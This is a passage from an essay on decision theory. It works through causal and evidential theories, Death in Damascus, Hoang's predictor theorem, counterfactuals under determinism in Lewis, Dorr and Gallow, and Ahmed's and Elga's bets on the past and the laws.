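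Removing the contradiction from the altered world would not settle the dispute, because the two sides also disagree about whether a correlation that the agent does not cause should guide her choice. Suppose the other agent matches the first one's action only 90% of the time, so that every outcome in the table can occur. Conditioning gives 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 for defecting, while the intervention still gives 2p and 2p + 1. Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate here too.

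### Where the action is in the graph

All these calculations assume that a single node represents the action. Soares and Fallenstein object that the theory doesn't explain how to find this node. A detailed enough description of a machine contains transistors, and one of a person contains neurons or subatomic particles, but nothing in either is labelled as the action. We can often treat some part of the system as the agent's choice, but this becomes difficult when an agent runs on several computers at once.

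A coarse graph with one node for the action may leave out details that matter to the decision. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an agent that may overheat, in an environment where some actions take more computation than others. A graph that omits the transistors may also omit the heat. They think some graph could probably represent the problem, though it is not obvious how. Part of the difficulty is deciding where to put the action node. If the heat comes from the computation that produces the action, it is upstream of the machine's output, so setting the output leaves the temperature unchanged. Placing the action node at the start of the computation would put the heat downstream, and the agent would then take it into account.

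The position of the node also matters in Newcomb's problem. Wolfgang Spohn argued that causal decision theory recommends taking one box if the causal model separates a decision from its execution, as his does. His view is unusual among causal decision theorists, but it shows that cutting the arrows into the action does not by itself determine an answer.

It may be unclear what setting a node involves, even after someone has drawn the nodes. MacDermott and colleagues explain that a causal model has to specify how to measure and how to intervene on each variable. In the twin case, changing "your policy" could mean changing what one physical machine does, which leaves the twin unchanged and fits Pearl's own physical notion of causation. It could also mean changing what the shared program does wherever it runs, which is how functional decision theory (FDT) treats a choice.

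### Death in Damascus

In the problems so far, intervention gives a definite recommendation because one option is better whatever the agent believes about the facts upstream of her action. In other problems, the recommendation depends on those beliefs, which depend on what she expects to do.

Gibbard and Harper took their example from an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him they have an appointment the next day. The man flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting for him, because Aleppo was the place in the appointment book all along. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death predicts perfectly, surviving is worth $1,000,000, and fleeing costs $1,000. Let q be the agent's probability that Death will be in Damascus. An intervention on her location leaves the appointment book as it is, so

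Stay: (1 − q) × $1,000,000

Flee: q × $1,000,000 − $1,000

She knows that Death will have predicted her correctly, so q equals her probability that she will stay.

| Her probability of staying | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $999,000 |
| 0.9 | $100,000 | $899,000 |
| 0.5005 | $499,500 | $499,500 |
| 0.1 | $900,000 | $99,000 |
| 0 | $1,000,000 | −$1,000 |

Whether she expects to stay or to flee, the other option looks far better. Philosophers call this decision instability. Neither option is ratifiable, meaning that neither has the highest expected utility on the assumption that she takes it. Conditioning on her action avoids the instability. Given that she stays she gets $0, and given that she flees she loses the $1,000 fare, so she should stay.

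Many causal decision theorists reply that the agent has not finished deliberating. Armendt (2019) observes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that deliberating can itself give a person new information. Someone who notices that she is inclined to stay has learned something about where Death will be, and she should use it. Skyrms modelled this as a gradual process. If she starts out 90% likely to stay, fleeing looks better, so she lowers that probability somewhat and calculates again. She repeats this until she is 50.05% likely to stay, when both options are worth $499,500 to her and she has no reason to adjust the probability further. Joyce holds that either option is rational for someone in that state, even though she will regret whichever she takes. Armendt concludes that instability is not a problem for the theory.

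Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood object that deliberation ought to end in an option, whereas here it ends in a set of probabilities. Schwarz objects that the process may itself be dangerous. He imagines that Death predicts correctly only 60% of the time, but that Death's sister will immediately kill anyone who ends up unsure what to do. The agent should surely choose one city, even though neither choice is ratifiable.

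A more serious objection concerns the value she attaches to her options once deliberation has settled. She is certain that she will die wherever she goes, but her calculation values each city at nearly half a million dollars. Ahmed turned this into a counterexample to causal decision theory by adding a coin whose fall Death cannot predict. Suppose that for $1 she can let the coin choose her city. She would then survive half the time, and the coin would be worth

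0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499,499

But the values of staying and fleeing add up to $999,000 whatever q is, so at least one of them is worth $499,500 or more. An agent who chooses by intervention therefore never buys the coin, even though it costs only a dollar and would give her an even chance of survival.

In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu defends the causal recommendation. He argues that the story is incomplete without an explanation of how Death can predict people so well but not the coin. After considering possible explanations, he no longer finds it clear that buying the coin is right, and he suggests that causal decision theorists may have to accept the counterintuitive advice. His demand for an explanation is reasonable, but the explanation need not be very strange. A predictor could know a lot about a person's habits of thought and nothing about a particular random device.

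### A prize that moves to the box you are least likely to take

The theorem in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) describes a kind of instability that does not depend on intervention. Hoang compares options by conditioning because he wants to use only the laws of probability. He counts a decision as counterfactually bad if another option has a higher expected reward. He also assumes that the agent is never certain what she will do and so gives every option a probability above zero, because conditioning on an option with zero probability is undefined.

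The theorem states that there is a decision problem with n options in which any such agent must assign a probability of at least 1 − 1/n to making a counterfactually bad decision. The proof constructs the problem:

1. The agent must choose one of n opaque boxes. She is certain that a predictor knows her data and her prior beliefs, and can therefore calculate the probability she assigns to choosing each box.
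2. At least one box has a probability of 1/n or less, because otherwise the probabilities would add up to more than 1. The predictor puts a reward of 1 in the first such box and leaves the others empty.
3. The agent knows this rule and her own probabilities, so she knows where the reward is. Choosing any other box is counterfactually bad.
4. She gives the box with the reward a probability of at most 1/n, and so she gives a probability of at least 1 − 1/n to making a bad choice.

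Suppose there are three boxes, and she assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to choosing the first, second and third. The reward is in the second box, so she is 70% confident that she will choose badly. If she notices this and becomes 90% confident of choosing the second box, with 5% for each of the others, the reward goes to the first box instead, and she is now 95% confident of choosing badly.

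Using the do-operation would not help her, because the reward depends on the probabilities she already has. In the first case, the second box is worth 1 and the others 0 whether she conditions on her choice or intervenes on it. The theorem implies that she cannot expect to pick the box with the reward, though she may still pick it. Hoang concludes that a decision procedure may often lead to the counterfactually best option, but that no procedure can guarantee it.

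The causal decision theorists' reply about deliberation also fails here. In Damascus, the values of the two cities change smoothly as the agent's probabilities change, so at some point they are equal and she can stop. With Hoang's boxes, one box is always worth 1 and the others are always worth 0. She could stop deliberating only if she were certain of choosing the box with the reward, but the predictor always puts the reward in a box to which she gives a probability of 1/n or less.

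This result depends on how precisely the predictor knows her probabilities. If there are two boxes and the predictor's estimates have a small random error, the chance that the first box holds the reward falls smoothly as she becomes more confident of choosing it. When she is equally likely to choose either box, both can be equally good, so she has a stable state again. The result changes little, however, if the agent is very confident instead of certain that the predictor knows her data and prior. Hoang shows that her probability of choosing badly is then still close to 1 − 1/n or higher.

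The theorem also does not apply to AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. The reward AIXI expects from an action cannot depend on the probability AIXI assigned to taking it. AIXI is in much the same position as Alexei with his video game, where nothing can examine him and respond to what it finds. Emmy, by contrast, lives in the same world as her predictors, and one of them could fill the boxes based on what it predicts she will choose.

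## What else would have been different: the past or the laws

Under determinism, it is difficult to construct a world in which someone acts differently, even when nobody has predicted the action. Suppose a committee chair asks for a volunteer at noon, and one member keeps her hand down. Let P be the complete state of the world ten thousand years ago, and let L be the true laws of nature. If determinism holds, P and L together entail that she keeps her hand down, so a world in which she raises it must have a different past or break one of our laws.

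A causal decision theorist would hold both the past and the laws fixed, because the member can influence neither, but then there is no world left in which she raises her hand. Schwarz, in *Decision-making under determinism*, traces the problem to the fact that what is outside an agent's control is not closed under logical consequence, meaning that facts she can't control can jointly entail one that she can. The past and the laws are both outside the member's control, but together they entail that her hand stays down, and whether she raises it is up to her.

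The same thing can happen without determinism. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, borrows an example from the philosophers Thomas McKay and David Johnson. You have a coin that you could flip but don't. You can't control the fact that it doesn't land heads, because nothing you could do would make it land heads. The same is true of tails. But you can control the fact that it lands neither heads nor tails, since it would land one way or the other if you flipped it. So you can control the conjunction of two facts without controlling either one.

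### An argument that nothing would have been different

Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, turns the difficulty into an argument with three plausible premises. Applied to the committee member, they are:

- **Past:** If she had raised her hand, the distant past would have been the same.
- **Laws:** If she had raised her hand, the actual laws would still have been true.
- **Closure:** Anything entailed by what would have been true would also have been true.

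Under determinism, the distant past and the laws entail every truth about the world. It follows that if she had raised her hand, everything actually true would still have been true, including that she kept it down. Dorr calls this conclusion Triviality. It implies that if she had raised her hand, she would have both raised it and kept it down. A contradiction entails everything, so by Closure she would also have turned into a butterfly.

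One could accept Triviality and conclude that counterfactuals about people make sense only if determinism is false. Dorr replies that we reason well about simple deterministic worlds containing only billiard balls or dominoes. Given a full description of a row of dominoes, we can work out which ones would ring a bell if they fell, and it is hard to believe that all such reasoning is mistaken. Accepting Triviality would also make decision theory useless. As Gallow points out, if nothing would have been different had the agent chosen differently, all her options have the same utility and no choice is irrational.

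That leaves the three premises. Lewis rejected Laws, Dorr rejects Past, and Gallow rejects Closure.

### Lewis's small miracle

Lewis (1979) argues in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* that history would have been exactly the same until shortly before noon. Then a few neurons in the member's brain would have fired in violation of our laws of nature, which Lewis calls a small miracle, and her hand would have gone up. After that, everything would again have followed our laws.

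The miracle breaks our laws but not the laws of the world where it happens. On Lewis's view, a law is a true generalization, so it has no exceptions in any world where it is a law. If the neurons fire in a way that one of our laws forbids, that generalization is false in their world and so is not a law there. The world Lewis imagines is therefore consistent.

He arrived at this world by ranking the respects in which one world can resemble another, from most to least important:

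1. Avoid large, widespread and varied breaches of our laws.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches ours exactly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local breaches of our laws.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity in particular facts.

The table applies the ranking to three worlds where the member raises her hand, on the assumption that the laws and the state of the world at any one moment together fix its entire past and future.

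| World | Breaches of our laws | Exact match with our history |
|---|---|---|
| The past differs and the laws hold | none | at no moment |
| A small miracle happens just before noon | one small breach | until the miracle |
| A small miracle happens, and further miracles then remove every trace of the raised hand | many varied breaches | before the miracle and after the removal |

The world with one small miracle is closer to the actual world than the one with a different past, because an exact match with the actual past matters more than avoiding a small breach of the laws. It is also closer than the world where every trace of the raised hand disappears. The hand has moved air, reflected light through the window and left memories in everyone who saw it, so removing every trace would take a large and varied miracle.

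The low weight on approximate similarity answers an objection to Lewis's earlier work. We think there would have been devastation if Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, but a world where a fault stops the launch is much more like ours than a ruined world is. Lewis could reply that the match is only approximate, because pressing the button would still have left traces.

Gallow considers Lewis's ranking unsuccessful, and irreversible processes give one reason to doubt it. Suppose someone drops an ice cube into her tea and it melts. If we take the exact state of the world ten minutes later, shift a few molecules slightly, and run the laws backwards, the ice cube does not re-form, because that would require an extremely precise arrangement of molecules. In a world with this past, nobody dropped the ice cube in. A small miracle then shifts the molecules back, and from that moment the world matches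 ours exactly. This world needs only one small miracle and matches our whole future, while the world Lewis wanted to rank closest matches our whole past. It is unclear why his ranking should place the world that matches our past closer.

Lewis's world also fits awkwardly with what the member thinks she controls, because one of our laws would have been false if she had raised her hand. Gallow complains that, on this view, your deciding not to read his paper would have had profound implications for fundamental physics. Lewis argued in later work that being able to do something that would require a broken law is different from being able to break one. The miracle happens before her hand moves, so raising her hand doesn't cause it. This answers the charge that he gives people supernatural powers, but the truth of the laws still depends counterfactually on whether she volunteers. Marc Lange and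 Boris Kment soften the result by allowing laws to be false, so that our laws would still have been laws if she had raised her hand. Dorr replies that even then they would not all have been true.

### Dorr's slightly different past

Dorr keeps the laws fixed and lets the past vary. On this view, if the member had raised her hand, particles would have had different positions and velocities at every earlier moment. Until shortly before noon, the differences would have been far too small to notice. The same people would have eaten the same breakfasts and come to the meeting.

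This small change is meant to protect our ordinary reasoning about counterfactuals. When we say that if John had forgotten to eat breakfast this morning, it would have been the first time in months, we rely on facts about his earlier breakfasts. Dorr argues that such reasoning needs only an approximate match with the actual past. His view also differs from the kind of backtracking on which the person at the cliff's edge would have had a parachute if she had jumped. A parachute would be a large change, so on Dorr's view she would still have died. A tiny change in the distant past also wouldn't usually fill the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, at least when the predictor can make mistakes.

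Lewis doubted that such a world exists. Small differences in the positions of particles soon grow into large ones, so he thought that two deterministic worlds like ours could not stay nearly alike for long. Dorr's answer begins with a mathematical property of our best deterministic theories. Let F(x, p) be the state that the laws produce from a starting state p after a time x. In these theories F is continuous, which has the following consequence. Choose any length of time t and any tolerance ε, however small. There will be starting states p′ close enough to the actual one, p, that

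distance between F(x, p′) and F(x, p) < ε for every x from 0 to t.

So if the past is finite, some lawful worlds stay as close to ours as we like until just before noon.

Dorr then uses the rapid growth of small differences to support his own view. If differences grew tenfold every second (an invented figure), a difference just large enough at noon to change what the member does would have been a tenth of that size one second earlier and 10⁻⁶⁰ of that size one minute earlier. Worlds that are almost identical until just before noon can therefore vary widely at noon, so she probably raises her hand in some of them.

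Continuity alone doesn't guarantee this, because she might keep her hand down in every world that stays close to ours. Dorr supports the further step with a much stranger event, in which all the air in a seminar room gathers in one corner. The laws allow this, since if we imagine air spreading out from the corner and then reverse the velocity of every molecule, the air will gather there again. To show that this could follow a history very close to ours, Dorr relies on a conjecture from statistical mechanics about macrostates, which are coarse descriptions of a system in terms of quantities such as temperature and pressure. According to the conjecture, once we know the present macrostate, knowing earlier ones adds almost nothing to what we can predict about later ones. Arrangements of molecules that lead to air in the corner should then be about as common among those with a past like ours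 as among all those that fit the present macrostate.

If a nearly identical history could lead to that, it could surely lead to a raised hand. Dorr doesn't expect anyone to prove the conjecture soon, even for a toy system, but physicists rely on it to derive equations that have proved extremely accurate. The argument also depends on the world being chaotic. In a universe with only a star and one planet orbiting it, small differences would grow slowly. Under the same laws, the planet could be a million kilometres further along its orbit today only if it had been noticeably out of place for most of its past.

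Even in our world, the match with the past can't be close in every respect we might think of. One such respect is whether the state of the world a million years ago, together with L, entailed that the member would keep her hand down at noon. It did, but if she had raised her hand and L had still been true, it would not have. Dorr credits Ahmed with observing that we can think about such questions, although they concern only the distant past.

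On this account, facts about the distant past would have been different if she had acted differently, although she can't affect them. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz says he would prefer a decision theory based on Dorr's counterfactuals to evidential decision theory (EDT). But he objects that even if the past depends on an agent's choice in this way, it would not have been different because of her choice, so we could not praise her for bringing about a better past. He seems right about praise, but whether the objection also counts against Dorr depends on whether an agent should ask what her action would bring about or simply how things would be if she did it.

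### Gallow's answer without a miracle or a different past

Gallow wants to hold both that no law would have been violated if the member had raised her hand and that the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. Lewis and Dorr each accept only one of these judgments. Gallow evaluates counterfactuals with causal models that work much like Pearl's graphs.

One model has two variables, one for whether she raises her hand and one for whether a miracle occurs. Gallow argues that the position of her hand does not influence whether a miracle occurs, so when we set the first variable to "raised", the second stays at "no miracle". Another model pairs the position of her hand with the initial conditions, which also stay the same when we set her hand to "raised". Gallow counts a counterfactual as true if it holds in some correct model, so on his view, if she had raised her hand, there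 would have been no miracle, and the initial conditions would also have been the same.

To show there is no influence, he asks whether the position of her hand settles the value of the other variable across nearby worlds, including worlds where she keeps her hand down in a slightly different way. If we choose nearby worlds as Lewis does, the worlds where she keeps it down differently contain a miracle, but the actual world, where her hand is also down, does not, so the position of her hand doesn't settle whether there is a miracle. If we choose them as Dorr does, no nearby world contains a miracle, so there is no variation for her hand to influence. A parallel argument works for the initial conditions.

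We cannot combine the two models. Gallow requires the variables in a model to be distinct, which means, among other things, that every combination of their values must be possible. A model with all three variables would allow a raised hand with no miracle and the same initial conditions, which determinism makes impossible. He also has an independent reason for the requirement. If a die lands on five and a model treats "high" and "odd" as separate variables, we have to accept either that the die would still have been odd if it had not landed high, or that it would still have been high if it had not landed odd. Both sound false, since the die could have landed on two instead.

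In return, Gallow gives up Closure. He accepts that there would have been no miracle and accepts that the initial conditions would have been the same, but not that both would have been true together. He also has no verdict on the claim that, if she had raised her hand, there would have been either a miracle or a different beginning. This is a considerable drawback, because the claim seems to follow from determinism alone. In a 1981 letter to the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, Lewis had sketched a semantics that gave up Closure, but he did not endorse it.

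It is therefore hard to say what world Gallow's account describes. He avoids contradiction by giving two partial descriptions, each consistent on its own, but no possible world fits both. Schwarz had already raised a worry about incomplete or inconsistent outcomes in decision theory when considering a similar proposal of his own. To know how good an option is, an agent may need to value everything that would happen as a whole, and Schwarz asks how she could do so if the option's consequences can't be combined. Gallow's account does match what the member thinks she controls when we ask about the past and the laws separately. When we ask about their conjunction, Gallow is unsure whether it is outside her control at all, and the coin example gives him some reason for doubt.

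### Why the choice of world usually makes no difference

Some of this disagreement may come from assuming that "if she had raised her hand" always means the same thing. Holguín and Teitel, in *On the plurality of counterfactuals*, argue that the debate over miracles has overlooked how much counterfactuals depend on context. Dorr himself notices that, given determinism, two rival claims can both sound obviously true. One is that if the member had raised her hand, history would have to have been different all the way back. The other is that if she had raised it, a miracle would have to have occurred. Each claim leads the listener to take something different for granted. But whatever the context, there is no possible world where she raises her hand and both P and L are true, so a decision theorist still has to choose what to give up.

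In everyday decisions, the choice has no effect on the result. Suppose the member would value the job at 10, would get nothing otherwise, and thinks the chair would pick her with a probability of 0.8 if she raised her hand. The value of raising it is then

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The chair sees her hand go up after a miracle in her brain on Lewis's account, and after a history with slightly different particles on Dorr's. In both worlds, the same people are in the room and the chair has the same preferences, so the probability is still 0.8. Gallow can use a single model for her hand, the chair's decision and the job, because every combination of their values is possible.

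The accounts can give different values only if she cares about something on which their worlds differ, such as the exact positions of ancient particles or whether L is true without exception. Someone deciding whether to volunteer rarely cares about either, but she would if she had bet money on one of them.

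## Bets on the past and on the laws of nature

Arif Ahmed designed two bets, one on the past and one on a law of nature. In both, causal decision theory (CDT) appears to give bad advice.

### A bet on the past

You are certain that determinism is true, and you must take either Bet 1 or Bet 2. Both are bets on the proposition P that yesterday's state of the universe and the laws of our world together entail that you take Bet 2.

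| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 10 | −1 |
| Bet 2 | 1 | −10 |

Bet 1 pays 9 more in each column. You can't influence yesterday or the laws, so a causal decision theorist gives P the same probability p under both options:

Bet 1: p × 10 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 11p − 1

Bet 2: p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−10) = 11p − 10

CDT therefore recommends Bet 1, however likely P is. But if you take Bet 1, the past and the laws determined that you would, so P is false and you lose 1. If you take Bet 2, P is true and you win 1, so nobody ever wins or loses 10. Kment compares taking Bet 1 to betting that you are not taking that very bet.

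The argument for Bet 1 has the same form as the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) holds that anyone drawn to the Newcomb argument is under some pressure to accept the one for Bet 1. But no one can get 10 from Bet 1, while a few people who take both boxes get $1,001,000 because an ordinary predictor sometimes makes a mistake.

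Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, make the stakes more lopsided. Simone is 99% confident of a proposition H about the past. She can accept a bet that wins her a car worth $10,000 if H is true and costs her $10 if it is false. She also knows that H and the laws together entail that she will not accept. The causal calculation values the bet at

0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90

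but she can accept it only if H is false, so accepting can only cost her $10. A causal decision theorist might answer, as in Damascus, that Simone should lose confidence in H as she leans towards accepting. Sandgren and Williamson reply that her deliberation would then settle where she is indifferent between accepting and refusing, which is still wrong.

### A bet on a law

In Ahmed's other case, you must affirm or deny a deterministic theory L, such as Newtonian mechanics. You get 1 if what you say is true and 0 if it is false, and you care about nothing else. If you are 90% confident of L, you should obviously affirm it.

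On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, however, you could have acted differently only if a small miracle had occurred, and L would then have been false. Suppose that you are equally likely to affirm or deny L whether or not it is true, and that if L is false, it would still be false whatever you did.

| What is actually the case | Probability | If you affirmed L | If you denied L |
|---|---|---|---|
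| L is true and you affirm it | 0.45 | you would win | you would win, because L would be false |
| L is true and you deny it | 0.45 | you would lose, because L would be false | you would lose |
| L is false and you affirm it | 0.05 | you would lose | you would win |
| L is false and you deny it | 0.05 | you would lose | you would win |

Affirming L is worth 0.45, and denying it is worth 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.55. Under Stalnaker's rule, you should therefore deny a theory that you are 90% sure is true. Denying also wins in the first row, the only row where affirming wins, so greater confidence in L narrows the gap but never reverses it.

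Dorr's counterfactuals, which hold the laws fixed and let the past vary slightly, give the right answer to both bets. If L is true and you had denied it, L would still have been true and you would have lost. If you had taken Bet 1, the past would have been different and P would have been false.

But a bet on the past can cause the same trouble for Dorr that a bet on the laws causes for Lewis. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, imagine a researcher who is sure of determinism and almost sure that the universe was once in a certain exact state. She must affirm or deny in print that it was in that state. On Dorr's account, the exact past would have been different if she had chosen differently, so CDT permits her to deny what she believes. Causal decision theorists can't easily dismiss the example as far-fetched, since their own best-known case involves a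 nearly infallible predictor.

### Elga's proof

Ahmed's arguments deal with particular versions of CDT, so a causal decision theorist could still hope that some better way of supposing an action would handle both kinds of bet. Elga proves that none can. He calls a decision theory suppositional if it values an option by the rule

U(A) = Σ Pᴬ(W) × V(W)

where Pᴬ gives your probabilities for the possible worlds W on the supposition that you do A. These must obey the laws of probability, and they must give A a probability of 1. They depend only on the option and on the probabilities you started with. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is suppositional, and so are Stalnaker's rule and imaging. Lewis's rule is too, if its dependency hypotheses yield the same way of supposing in every decision.

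In Elga's example, you can raise your hand or keep it down. D is a deterministic theory that you think more likely true than false. H says that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that you raise your hand. You face two problems with the same probabilities but different payoffs:

- **The law bet.** Raising your hand affirms D and keeping it down denies D. You get 1 for a truth and 0 for a falsehood.
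- **The Newcomb bet.** You get M if H is true, whatever you do, and an extra T if you keep your hand down. H plays the part of the million in the opaque box, and T plays the part of the extra $1,000.

Most causal decision theorists would want to raise their hand in the law bet and keep it down in the Newcomb bet. No suppositional theory can require both, and the proof has four steps.

1. Write down the probabilities on each supposition.

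| | H and D | H but not D | D but not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing you raise your hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing you keep it down | 0 | d | e | f |

If D is true and you raise your hand, the state of the world in 1900 and D must together entail that you raise it, so H is true. That explains the zero in the first row, and similar reasoning explains the other zero. Each row adds up to 1.

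2. In the law bet, raising your hand is worth the probability of D, which is a. Keeping it down is worth the probability that D is false, which is d + f. To require you to raise it, the theory needs

a > d + f.

3. In the Newcomb bet, raising your hand is worth M(a + b) and keeping it down is worth Md + T. To require you to keep it down, the theory needs a + b − d < T/M. It has to do so for every positive M and T, and T/M can be as small as we like, so

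a + b ≤ d.

4. It follows that d + f < a ≤ d − b, so f + b < 0. But f and b are probabilities and can't be negative.

The proof uses the assumption that the theory is suppositional when it puts the same a and d into steps 2 and 3. Only the payoffs differ between the problems, so supposing an option must give the same results in each. Step 1 also uses the assumption when it gives impossible combinations a probability of zero.

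A theory can avoid this problem by not being suppositional. Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory, for example, allows both choices, though Elga notes that it faces a proposed counterexample.

Toby Solomon had argued that a causal decision theorist who is certain she can't influence whether a proposition is true should leave its probability unchanged when she supposes an act. Elga also proves that she can't always do this for both H and D. If the choice makes no difference to H, then a + b = d. If it makes no difference to D, then a = e, and both equal the probability of D. Since d + e + f = 1, we get 2a + b + f = 1, so a can't be more than 0.5. Someone who thinks a deterministic theory is more likely true than false therefore cannot hold fixed both the relevant fact about the past and the theory itself.

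Hedden's remaining objection to Lewis's dependency hypotheses rests on the same difficulty. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* opens with a bet that illustrates it. You win $1 if the past and the laws determine that you accept the bet, and lose $1 if they don't. If determinism is true, accepting guarantees that you win $1. But an agent who follows causal decision theory and starts out only 20% likely to accept would value the bet at 0.2 × $1 − 0.8 × $1 = −$0.60 and turn it down.

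Hedden points out, in a passage McNamara quotes, that things you can't influence may entail what you do. If a dependency hypothesis includes a past and laws that entail that you decline the bet, it contradicts the supposition that you accept, so Lewis's rule assigns no value to accepting. Gallow replies that Lewis required each hypothesis to be compatible with every option. This requirement keeps the values defined, but it also prevents any hypothesis from stating both the complete past and deterministic laws, even though you can't influence either and this bet depends on what they jointly entail.

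### Whether the bet on the past is a real decision

Joyce defends CDT by denying that it has to give advice about the bet on the past. When you decide whether to carry an umbrella, you can describe the world as rainy or dry, and either description leaves both options open even if determinism is true. But the payoffs of Ahmed's bet depend on P, and whether P is true settles which bet you take. Joyce says that someone who frames a choice this way is engaged in "an epistemic exercise, not an agential one". That person is finding out what they will do, so the causal argument for Bet 1 doesn't apply.

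This is more careful than an earlier reply by Jordan Howard Sobel, who argued that an agent facing a perfect predictor can't consistently think that both options are open to her. If the same argument applied to determinism in general, someone who believed in determinism would have no decisions to make.

Joyce's reply still leaves CDT without a recommendation when one bet is sure to win and the other is sure to lose. The reply also has trouble with cases where the past rules out only some options. In an example from Sandgren and Williamson, you have three options, and the past was in one of three states, each of which rules out one option.

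| | State P | State Q | State R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 100, but ruled out | 0 | 0 |
| Option B | 10 | 0, but ruled out | 10 |
| Option C | 10 | 10 | 0, but ruled out |

Anyone who takes A gets 0, and anyone who takes B or C gets 10. If the three states are equally likely, an ordinary causal calculation gives A a value of about 33 and B and C a value of about 7 each, so it recommends the only option that is sure to pay nothing. Joyce can't easily deny that this is a decision, because every state leaves two options open.

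According to Williamson and Sandgren, Solomon thinks that we must reject the possibility of determinism, at least while we are deciding what to do. This would prevent the conflict between the past and the laws, but it is an awkward requirement for someone who has to bet on whether a deterministic theory is true.

### Keeping the law true

Williamson and Sandgren want a causal decision theorist to affirm L exactly when she thinks it is more likely true than false. They offer two ways to keep L true when she supposes that she acts differently.

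One proposal uses impossible worlds, which are representations of how things could not be. On this proposal, which follows the philosopher Daniel Nolan, the nearest world where you deny L can have our past and our laws, even if these entail that you affirm L. Denying a true L would then lose. In the example above, affirming is worth 0.9 and denying is worth 0.1. The proposal also avoids Elga's proof, because the combinations he gave zero probability can now have positive probability.

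They need a further rule to limit contradictions. If you will in fact affirm L, a world where you both affirm and deny it matches ours in one more respect than a world where you only deny it. You would win in that contradictory world, so "if you denied L, you would win" might be true again. To prevent this, they count a world as less similar to ours the more impossible events it contains. The agent must also assign a value to a world that could not exist, which was Schwarz's earlier worry about such proposals.

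Their other method uses only possible worlds. They take the bet to be about whether our own world obeys L, where "our own world" refers to the same world whatever we suppose. If you imagine acting differently, you imagine a world that breaks L, but it is still true that ours obeys it. Affirming is again worth 0.9.

Treating the bet as a claim about one fixed world creates a technical problem. Such a claim is either true in every possible world or false in every one, so some standard accounts of probability would assign it 1 or 0 rather than 0.9. An opponent can also insist that the bet is about whichever world the agent would be in if she chose differently. Williamson and Sandgren can answer that this bet isn't a coherent decision, because her choice would affect which dependency hypothesis is true.

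Both methods make the bet on the past harder for CDT. They show how P can stay the same whichever bet you take, and CDT then recommends Bet 1. Williamson and Sandgren give an even simpler bet with the same fault. It costs you $10 if you actually take it and pays you $100 if you actually don't, and you get nothing if you decline. Nobody can win the $100. Yet if you think you are only 10% likely to take it, and hold that fact fixed, the causal calculation gives

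0.1 × (−$10) + 0.9 × $100 = $89.

They accept that such cases are counterexamples to CDT as philosophers usually state it, and they change the decision rule to deal with them.

### Leaving out what the facts rule out

On the new rule, which Sandgren and Williamson call selective causal decision theory, you first cross out any combination of an option and a dependency hypothesis that you know would violate the actual laws. You then rescale the probabilities of the hypotheses that remain:

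EU(A) = Σ P(K | not Xᴬ) × V(AK)

Here Xᴬ is the proposition that one of the hypotheses crossed out for A is true. In the bet on the past, you cross out P for Bet 1 and not-P for Bet 2, so Bet 1 is worth −1 and Bet 2 is worth 1. Simone's bet is worth −$10, so she refuses it. In an ordinary Newcomb problem, there is nothing to cross out, and the rule still recommends taking both boxes.

The rule can be combined with either way of keeping L true. You then affirm L in the original law bet, because you don't know which choice L determines. But suppose a physicist tells you that if L is true, it determines that you won't affirm it. You should now cross out the outcome where you win by affirming L, so under the rule you should deny L. This is the right choice, because you can't win by affirming it.

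It is less clear how sure you must be that a combination violates a law. Suppose you are 99% confident that P determines that you take Bet 2 and that P's falsity determines that you take Bet 1. If the rule requires certainty, you cross out no combinations and take Bet 1, although you will very probably lose. Sandgren and Williamson also consider requiring only high confidence, or requiring knowledge, but do not choose among the three. Requiring certainty lets a very small doubt reverse the advice, but a lower threshold looks arbitrary.

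Kment avoids a threshold. His rule holds fixed every fact that the decision doesn't causally affect. Under determinism, those facts may leave no world where the agent takes a given option, so Kment evaluates each option on the assumption that they allow it. If determinism is true and the facts allow Bet 1, they also determine that the agent takes it, so Bet 1 is worth −1. By the same reasoning, Bet 2 is worth 1.

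If you are unsure whether the unaffected facts determine your choice, the rule mixes EDT and CDT:

U(A) = r × (A's value by EDT) + (1 − r) × (A's value by CDT)

The weight r is the probability that those facts determine your choice, given that they allow A. You calculate the EDT value assuming that they determine your choice, and the CDT value assuming that they don't.

This has a large effect on Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, you are equally likely to make either choice, and you give a probability of only 1% to the facts determining which. Then r is 0.005/0.995, or about 0.005, for both options:

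One box: 0.005 × $990,000 + 0.995 × $500,000 ≈ $502,500

Both boxes: 0.005 × $11,000 + 0.995 × $501,000 ≈ $498,500

So a 1% credence in determinism is enough to make you take one box. Kment accepts that someone certain of determinism should take one box, even if the predictor can make mistakes, and he argues against the principle that implies otherwise. Most causal decision theorists would find this hard to accept, since Newcomb's problem is the main motivation for their theory.

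Kment's rule also sometimes tells you to deny a law that you believe. Suppose you know that exactly one of these is true:

- L is true and determines that you deny it (probability 0.6).
- L is true and determines that you affirm it (probability 0.1).
- L is false and the laws leave your choice open (probability 0.3).

You are 70% confident of L. But affirming L is compatible with the facts only in the last two cases, and within those the probability of L is 0.1/0.4 = 1/4. Denying L is compatible with the facts only in the first and last cases, where the probability that L is false is 0.3/0.9 = 1/3. The rule therefore recommends denying L. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, because supposing that you affirm L rules out the case that contributed most of your confidence in L.

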